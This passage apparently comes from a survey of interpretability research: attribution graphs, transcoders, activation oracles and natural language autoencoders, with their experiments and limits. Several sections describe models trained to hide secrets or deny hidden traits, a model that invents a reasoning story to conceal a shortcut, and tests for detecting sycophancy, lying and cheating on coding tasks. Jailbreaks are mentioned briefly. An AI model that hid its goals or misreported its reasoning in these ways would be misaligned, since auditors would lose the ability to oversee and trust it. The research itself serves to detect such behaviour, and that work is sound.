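Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the next step is to prune it. By default, the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand to make the graphs readable. On a prompt with an invented acronym, the default left 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70, while a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87.

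People then group features with similar roles into *supernodes*. For example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered on the acronym prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how good their manual groupings were. *ADAG* (2026) automatically clusters features into supernodes and writes a description of each one.

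Researchers can follow a feature's outgoing edges up the finished graph to see what it causes. They can also start from the output or a feature and follow incoming edges down until they reach a token or an error term, to find what caused it.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might identify Texas first and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

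Tracing the graph down from "Austin" led to features that promote this word, which received input from Texas features and from features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features received input from Dallas features. Tracing up from Dallas showed the same route through Texas, but also direct edges from Dallas features to Austin features that bypass Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals, but the features for naming a capital barely changed. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They also replaced the Texas features on the original prompt with California features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link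 from Dallas to Austin would not explain this result, so it is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state.

Researchers used the same method to find a form of planning in rhymed verse. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Tracing down from the word "rabbit", the researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Tracing up from the "rabbit" features, they found features that promote comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" changed the predicted final word, but only when done at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" features made the line end with the chosen word 70% of the time. The researchers found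 features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

### What the interventions test

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions comes from how the interventions are done. To intervene on a feature, the experimenters calculate altered MLP outputs in advance and fix the model's MLP outputs at those values up to a chosen layer, with attention frozen. This nearly guarantees that the feature's direct effects match the graph. If a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C and C promoting a word, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically. The effects on C and the word are the real test. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

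Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their choices made the interventions more likely to succeed. They usually tried several layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero was often not enough to change the output, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value.

Their broader tests gave mixed results. They removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72, though some of this probably comes from the built-in agreement on direct effects. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. So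 a graph is more reliable for nearby effects than for the long chains that lead from a question to an answer.

### Where the graph goes blank

Lindsey and colleagues judge that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they caution that even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

Error terms are one common obstacle to tracing influence, because nothing in the graph feeds into them and a path that reaches one cannot be followed any further down. In one case, a model refused a request for password-stealing software that someone had disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph showed features related to refusal but not how the model had recognised the request. This is a serious gap for anyone hoping to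 use graphs to check a model's safety, since transcoders are likely to be least accurate on unusual inputs.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, although a feature can matter because something switched it off. In the small network in the first section, $x_2$ kept $h_2$ switched off, but the breakdown gave $x_2$ no credit for that. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph of a Michael Jordan prompt alone would not have included the suppressed features.

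### Why the model attended where it did

Freezing attention makes the edges linear, but it also leaves the attention patterns unexplained. For example, one prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally and breaks off in the next sentence, just after a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" as the next word. The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it attended to that word instead of another.

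Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. A head calculates a score for each pair of positions. The *query* position is the one receiving information, and the *key* position is the one that might supply it. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at these positions, the score is $x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$. Writing each residual stream as a sum of sparse autoencoder features turns this into a sum over pairs of features:

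$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the feature strengths at the query and key positions, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions. The largest terms show which pairs of features most increased the head's attention.

The researchers also need to know which attention heads are responsible for each edge. This is difficult with transcoder features many layers apart, because information can pass between them through an enormous number of chains of heads. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge covers only one layer and they can split it among that layer's heads. But paths through MLP blocks are then no longer linear, which makes those edges more specific to the prompt.

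On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, some attention heads copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features only for the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

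The new method also gave a surprising account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads responded when the colour fitted the fruit and others when it did not; the model did not seem to recall the colour of bananas and then compare it with "yellow". At the query position, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The original graphs kept attention frozen, so they could not explain why the model used different heads for the yellow and red versions of the prompt.

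Attribution graphs still leave parts of the computation unexplained. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the model found the right option by attending to "correct answer" features, but error terms obscured how it had calculated those features. Positions also compete for a head's attention, so a full explanation would have to cover why the head attended less to the other positions. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find this.

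*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of the effects required 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. These simpler explanations describe the retrained model, though, and the original may work differently.

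### One prompt at a time

In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published replications and extensions of the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the method reproduced many of the original findings in small open models. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B activated Texas features and then features for saying "Austin", again with direct shortcuts from Dallas. The two-step route is therefore not specific to Claude or to Anthropic's own transcoders. But in many cases, error terms still blocked the important paths.

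The replication also describes the graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show separate features for combinations of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Training rewards a transcoder for accurate outputs but not for preserving the geometry of the activations, so the transcoder can break a smooth structure into a table of special cases.

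Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested this on a task that researchers already partly understood. GPT-2 has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that, for any starting year, promote later years and suppress earlier ones. The task-relevant features in Goodfire's CLT behaved differently. One was active only for starting years from about 1706 to 1714. Others promoted large numbers largely regardless of the starting year. Another responded to odd starting years by promoting even numbers, which doesn't help find a later year.

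Part of the difference may come from using a single graph, for the year 1711, to choose features, whereas the earlier study combined many prompts. The joint replication also points to sparsity, which favours features that are active on few inputs. Either way, someone who had only the graph for 1711 would probably not have found the general rule.

Ameisen and colleagues ran into a related problem with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The graphs for two prompts may therefore have no features in common even if the model does the same thing on both.

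### When two steps appear as one

CLTs produce shorter graphs than per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. CLTs also leave less to the error terms. For another prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. The joint replication also found better replacement scores for CLTs on GPT-2, even with similar numbers of parameters. But these scores measure how much of the influence passes through features, so they would not drop if the CLT left out a real step.

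The logical network mentioned in the previous section shows how this can happen. Its builders set the weights by hand so that it computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$, where each input is +1 or −1. The first layer compares the inputs:

$$e = \mathrm{relu}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{relu}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{relu}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{relu}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same goes for $g$ and $h$ with the other pair. The second layer combines the results as $i = \mathrm{relu}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

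The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each activated on only one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and they wrote the final answer directly to the second layer. The graph would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, whereas in the real network it depends on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept the two steps separate.

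The penalty encourages this because it rises only slightly when an active feature writes to additional layers. It depends on the length of the feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector. If a feature writes with strength 1 to each of four layers, this length is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Four separate features, each writing with strength 1 to one layer, would have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore lower when the CLT computes something in an early layer and writes the result directly to later layers, without using features in between.

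In real language models, the evidence is indirect. In a CLT trained on GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence, which includes a list of verbs that ends with "sell". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence that the researchers had made up. The researchers found no such features in the CLT graph, which made the recitation look like pure memorisation.

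One reader of the work argued that a missing step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on values other than +1 and −1. One of the researchers agreed that this would be a useful test but replied that two circuits can give the same output on every input and still work differently, just as there are several ways to multiply. This reply is right because the graphs are meant to show how the model reached its answer. Another reader pointed out that the licence example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. The researchers answered that the loss function makes such omissions likely, but they had not yet shown this with further cases.

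A third reader had already tried something close to the researchers' preferred remedy, which is to penalise a feature's decoder vectors separately for each layer. In CLTs for Qwen 3, this made little difference to how unevenly the active features were spread across layers. The attempt was informal, but it raises doubts about whether the joined penalty is the main cause in real models. The researchers also concede that they don't know Gemma's real mechanism, so they cannot rule out that the CLT is right and the extra steps are artifacts of the per-layer transcoders.

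Even so, the toy network shows that a step's absence from a CLT graph is only weak evidence that the model doesn't perform it. The evidence for the Texas features is stronger, because the CLT included them even though its training favors skipping such steps, and because swapping them changed the answer.

### Open tools and other building blocks

Researchers outside the large laboratories can now build these graphs. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open library for finding circuits made of transcoder features. By the time of the joint replication, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. In 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs that also trace attention. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes both images and text. It used per-layer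 transcoders and human experts to identify the final circuits.

The scores have improved for some small models. *CLT-Forge* reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, although its graphs still freeze attention. But improving a transcoder on one measure can worsen it on another. In the joint replication, skip transcoders for GPT-2 had a lower reconstruction error than plain ones but mostly worse replacement scores. The researchers also trained some skip transcoders further to match GPT-2's final predictions. The gap (KL divergence) between the two sets of predictions shrank from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

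Researchers can also build the graph without a transcoder. Arora and colleagues trace influence between the model's own MLP neurons, and *ADAG* uses their method for its experiments. Because these neurons belong to the target model, there is no imitation that could skip a step and no reconstruction error to account for. *ADAG* still treats nonlinear functions as multipliers that are constant for a given input, and it does not trace how the model calculated its attention patterns. Its graphs are therefore specific to one input and do not explain why the model attended where it did.

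## Explainers that answer questions about a model's activations

With transcoders and attribution graphs, people still have to work out what the features mean and how they fit together. Another approach is to pass the activations to a second language model and ask about them in English, for example "What is the secret word?" The answer is easy to read, but it doesn't show how the second model reached it.

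### Putting an activation into a prompt

A language model turns each token of its prompt into a vector. An activation is also a vector, so researchers can insert one from the target model into the explainer's prompt, at the position of a placeholder token, and write the rest of the prompt as ordinary text. The explainer is usually a copy of the target model, so it already uses vectors of the same kind.

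In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes, which answers questions about activations without any training. They insert the activation of a single token into a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and let the model complete the sentence. Researchers usually try inserting it at every layer and apply a generous standard, counting the method as successful if the correct answer appears in any of the outputs.

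Later that year, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained the second model to answer questions about activations. Their dataset, LatentQA, contains conversations in which the target model follows an instruction, such as talking like a pirate, along with questions and answers about its behaviour. The second model, or *verbalizer*, receives activations from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to give the known answer.

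Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to many more kinds of question. Training an activation oracle changes only a small set of added weights. The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder for each activation, and the question. Near the start of the oracle's own processing, each activation $v$ from the target model modifies the vector $h$ at its placeholder:

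$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Suppose the placeholder's vector $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5. Rescaling the activation (0, 20) to that length and adding it gives (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The activation (0, 2) gives the same result. The oracle therefore receives the activation's direction but not its size, and activations from different layers arrive at the same scale. Pan and colleagues had instead replaced the placeholder's vector with the activation. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement, the activations grew too large during training.

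### Training on questions with known answers

The oracles train on about a million examples. Some are LatentQA questions about a model's *system prompt*, the instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. Others are yes-or-no questions drawn from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In the remaining 600,000 or so, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. These examples need no labels, so researchers can make them from any text.

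Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for three open models and for Claude Haiku 3.5. They compared untrained copies of these models with oracles trained on the system prompt questions alone, on those plus classification, and on both plus token prediction. Oracles trained on all three tasks did best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, they also kept the total at 400,000 examples and used 60% of them for token prediction. The oracle improved on most tests even though it had fewer examples of answering questions, and it improved again with the full million examples.

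### Secrets a model was trained to keep

The main tests used *model organisms*, models that researchers had trained to have a known hidden trait. In the Taboo game, a model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. Other models assume that the user is male or female but deny doing so, or follow encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracles were trained only on the original models, which lacked these traits.

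The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It identified the encoded instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It also outperformed the other interpretability methods at identifying the user's gender. On the encoded instructions, however, the oracle did worse than a prompting method in which the researchers wrote the start of a sentence, such as "The secret is", and let the model finish it.

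A score of 21% is a clear improvement, but the oracle was still wrong about four times out of five. It never learned in training to express uncertainty, so it usually gives an answer even without good grounds for one.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracle on models fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. They gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same harmless prompt, and an auditing agent used its answers to guess what the training had changed. The average score was 2 out of 5, level with an existing method that had needed around 100 trial runs to tune. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the training, such as finance, but did not recognize that anything was wrong with the model. Only one of the six models misbehaved outside its subject,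 so a higher score may have been impossible. The oracle could detect a topic added by the training, but the experiment did not test whether it could uncover a broader goal.

### Answers that pass through a few concepts

An oracle receives the whole activation, so people cannot tell which part of it led to a given answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, addressed this by passing the information through a sparse list of concepts. An encoder turns the activation $a$ at each token into

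$$a' = W_{emb}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,a + b)$$

where TopK keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts. A decoder, which is a copy of the target model with some added weights, then receives only $a'$ and the question. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to choose concepts that are useful for many different questions.

Huang and colleagues trained both parts on short passages of web text, each split into three segments of 16 tokens. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, processed the first two segments. The encoder compressed the activations from the second, and the decoder used the result to predict the third. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what the target model assumes about its user, such as whether they are married.

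Even with the bottleneck, the decoder, given enough training, answered questions about gender and age, topics held out of training, about as well as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations. It did poorly with a frozen sparse autoencoder as the encoder, so the concepts had to be learned together with the decoder.

The results on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, were less even. For requests disguised as part of a dream, the decoder identified what the model was about to do 50% of the time, and no other method reached 30%. For another type of jailbreak, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success, so the 16 concepts had left out most of what it needed. In another test, Huang and colleagues gave the target model the answer to a question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked how it had found the answer,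 the model tended to make up a clever calculation. The decoder without a bottleneck revealed the shortcut most often, followed closely by LatentQA.

The bottleneck lets people inspect the concepts behind an answer. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. The same label also covers full stops and references to future events, which weakens the support for the decoder's answers. This evidence also cannot show that concern about liability caused the refusals.

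Llama's mistakes with decimals are a better example. The model often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what else the model was considering, the decoder mentioned dates and times about 30% of the time, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error, which supports the decoder's explanation.

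### Answering from the text alone

A verbalizer can supply a correct answer that the target model never represented, as in the Eiffel Tower example in the first section. Anthropic acknowledges this risk in its summary of the work on activation oracles.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared verbalizers with an *input-only baseline*, an ordinary copy of the model that received the original input text and the question but no activations. The comparison used factual questions from earlier work on verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and the LatentQA verbalizer both had an average accuracy of 0.64. On Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 0.68 and LatentQA scored 0.61. Patchscopes scored only 0.38 on Llama and 0.27 on Ministral.

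Li and colleagues then checked whether a verbalizer could be recovering the input text from the activations and working from that. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama.

| Question | Verbalizer with activations | Llama with original text | Llama with reconstructed text |
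|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The reconstructed text was nearly as useful as the original, and answers based on it were at least as good as the verbalizer's on four of the six questions. A verbalizer could therefore succeed through *text inversion*, which means recovering the input text from the activation and reasoning from that text. The verbalizer did better on the two questions about athletes, perhaps partly because the scoring counted only the first 20 tokens of each answer, which favoured a model trained to answer briefly.

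These results do not show whether the verbalizer used text inversion or read what the target model knows, because the two models know the same facts. Li and colleagues therefore trained the target model on biographies of invented people, which contained facts the verbalizer did not have, such as each person's home country and favourite food. They then gave the verbalizer the target model's activations from prompts containing those people's names.

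When the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, the verbalizer got the country right 72% of the time. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes before training the target model, its accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, so it was mostly guessing from the name. When the attributes were invented words, it got nothing right.

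The zero is partly ambiguous because the invented facts may have been hard to find in the activations at all. In a version with at most ten possible values per attribute, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations reached only 18 to 38% accuracy. In a clearer, reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on the invented facts and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. The verbalizer still gave the "correct" answers 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these were probably lucky guesses among a few values, but the invented words themselves must have come from the verbalizer rather than from Llama's activations.

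Activation oracles do somewhat better on this kind of test. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with shuffled attributes and used oracles that had never trained on the invented people. Accuracy was about 5% for untrained copies, about 14% for oracles of the open models, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. So oracles can report some knowledge that is in neither the prompt nor their own training, though they miss most of it.

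### Vague answers and invented details

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the released oracles on reasoning by Qwen3 32B, a task people might want to use them for. Of 77 sets of answers about maths, physics and logic problems, 49.4% were too vague to be useful. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true on almost any hard problem.

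More specific answers were often wrong. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle described the model as considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens. These are *confabulations*, specific claims with no basis in the model or its input.

Jakkli and colleagues then designed tasks that text inversion could not solve. In one, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem just before the model wrote it. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369.

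Another task was to detect sycophancy, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user but gives other reasons for the change. Jakkli and colleagues measured performance with the *AUC*, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen sycophantic case higher than a non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is chance. The oracle reached 0.60, but on only 20 prompts. A simple classifier on the same activations reached 0.77, which is probably too high because they tested it on its training examples.

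The clearest test used puzzles with and without a necessary piece of information. Jakkli and colleagues took harmless phrases from the model's reasoning about the complete puzzles and inserted them into its reasoning about the incomplete ones. The oracle then received activations for the same words in both cases, though only one version of the puzzle lacked information. It gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing information.

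They also asked why the model was about to go back on a step in its reasoning. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason about 10% of the time, or about 5% after they removed cases that another model could answer from the preceding text. They then edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to reconsider, without changing the words at the oracle's position. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases. In all eight, the new answer repeated a keyword that appeared just before that position.

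The oracles did extract some information from activations. When Jakkli and colleagues added a faint "pirate" direction to the model's activations, the oracle detected it before the model's writing had visibly changed. It also picked the correct reason for reconsidering a step from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model given only the text, though the test had just 15 questions. On topics censored in China, however, the oracle did as well or better without activations, because it had already learned the facts in training. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every future evaluation also test the oracle without activations.

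### Writing better questions

Part of the problem may be that LatentQA rewards guessing. Its questions are often about details of a prompt that may be impossible to find in the activations, so the best an oracle can do is make up a plausible answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) replaces them with questions whose answers are plausibly in the activations but not easy to guess from the preceding text alone.

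Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the questions by splitting a model's reasoning in two and asking about the second part. The oracle has to answer from activations in the first part. They also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, trained it to predict text that the target model had written, and doubled the strength with which activations enter the prompt.

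Bauer and colleagues measured progress with AObench, a new benchmark of eleven tasks. Some come from earlier studies, such as finding the Taboo word and detecting missing information. Another gives the oracle activations for identical words in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. On a scale where 0 is chance, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions alone raised it to 0.310. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so many answers are still vague. The score for avoiding false details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, although it fell at first as the oracle learned to make more specific claims. Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal and the gains in usability as substantial. They designed the benchmark and the training around the same two conditions, so the oracle may improve less on other tasks.

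They dispute part of the earlier criticism. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question, so their accuracy can be at chance even when they give "Yes" a higher probability in the cases where it is correct. On one sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. This is a good reason to use AUC, but it doesn't explain the 0.60 that Jakkli and colleagues found, because that was already an AUC. Differences between the two tests may explain why their result was lower.

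Repeating a question also helps to filter out false answers. On the Taboo game, the oracle's accuracy from a single activation was 46.6%. When Bauer and colleagues accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were correct, but only 19.4% of cases had an accepted answer.

It is also unclear whether oracles do better than a model that only reads the text. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same questions with the preceding text in place of activations, and it performed about as well. They are not confident enough in that run to treat it as strong evidence. Oracles trained on narrow tasks matched simple classifiers but never clearly beat them. Bauer and colleagues expect that natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text and rebuild the activations from that text, will eventually be a better starting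 point for training.

### When an oracle stops reporting a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle can get worse when someone tries to specialize it by training it on the activations of a model suspected of hiding something. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with five different words, then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. All the oracles answered the same training questions, so only the source of the activations differed.

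An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same word. These figures are for models that gave hints freely and were trained only on the game. All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse, and their scores were closer together.

The blind spot was specific to the word. When a model had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but report "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The information still reached the oracle, since a simple classifier could identify the word from the oracle's internal activations. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes that training had made to the oracle's middle layers, the word became more likely to appear in its answers.

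A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret word, which was present throughout its training activations but hardly ever part of a correct answer. The failing oracles were often confident in their wrong answers, so an auditor can't rely on their confidence to spot the errors. The finding covers only one model family and a simple word game. Still, it is a reason to train the oracle on a version of the model from before the model learned the suspected secret, as Karvonen and colleagues did, although an auditor may not have such a version.

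### Looking up similar activations

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked whether an explainer needs to be trained. Their system, HARP, stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, together with the text around each one. To interpret a new activation, a language model searches for similar stored activations and looks for a theme in their texts. It averages the activations that share the theme to get a direction, subtracts that direction from the new activation, and searches again using what remains.

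On the Taboo game, the oracle scored 80%, HARP 73% and a sparse autoencoder 51%. These scores also count related guesses, such as "fire" for "flame", so they are not comparable with the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported. HARP came this close to the oracle with just one search, which suggests that much of the oracle's success here comes from recognising activations like those in its training data. On the user's gender, HARP scored 94% and the oracle 91%.

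HARP had a larger advantage in detecting a given concept. Against all the negative examples, its AUC was 0.89 and the oracle's was 0.88. Against texts on a closely related topic that avoided the concept itself, HARP's AUC was 0.86 and the oracle's was 0.76. The oracle seems to have relied more than HARP on the general topic.

HARP also listed the main concepts in a passage more completely than either trained method. But those concepts are in the passage's text, so this test has the weakness that Li and colleagues identified. HARP did poorly on US congressional bills until Balasubramanian and Feizi added legal documents to its database. That is much easier than retraining an oracle, but they made no comparable change to the oracle. The results show that current tests seldom require more than a search through examples, which leaves open whether trained oracles can do more.

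Reading what a model wrote can also work better than questioning its activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared methods of detecting sycophancy, lying, cheating on coding tasks and similar behaviour in Qwen3.6-27B. A more capable model that read only the transcript had an average AUC of 0.828, compared with 0.796 for an activation oracle. The best method, at 0.907, was to train Qwen itself to answer questions about its behaviour in a separate role, rewarding answers that matched what it did. This "observer" shares the model's weights and has access to everything the model computed during the conversation, while the oracle receives only a selection of activations. Two larger models trained on the same questions reached only 0.684 and 0.647 from the transcript, so the observer's success did not come from the training questions alone.

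## Explainers that turn activations into text and back

Researchers can train an activation oracle only on questions whose answers they already know, whereas a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) needs no questions. An NLA is a pair of language models: a *verbalizer* that turns an activation into a short English text, and a *reconstructor* that tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried information about it. Researchers can measure this closeness for any activation, so they can train an NLA on ordinary documents without labels.

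In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a closely related design and published it two months earlier as "cycle-consistent activation oracles". Chalnev first trained his verbalizer to answer questions and predict nearby words, as an activation oracle does, while Anthropic first trained its verbalizer to write summaries.

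### Training the two halves

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces that token's embedding, and the verbalizer writes four or five short snippets describing the activation. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the snippets, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

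If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the verbalizer's text and $R(z)$ the reconstructor's guess, the loss is the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA's fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the NLA has to recover only the activation's direction.

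Plain copies of the target model make a poor starting point because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. In some early runs the text stayed garbled even as the FVE rose. The first stage of training is therefore supervised. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and listed the features a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. However, the verbalizer learns to describe a model's "thinking" from another model's guesses about it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

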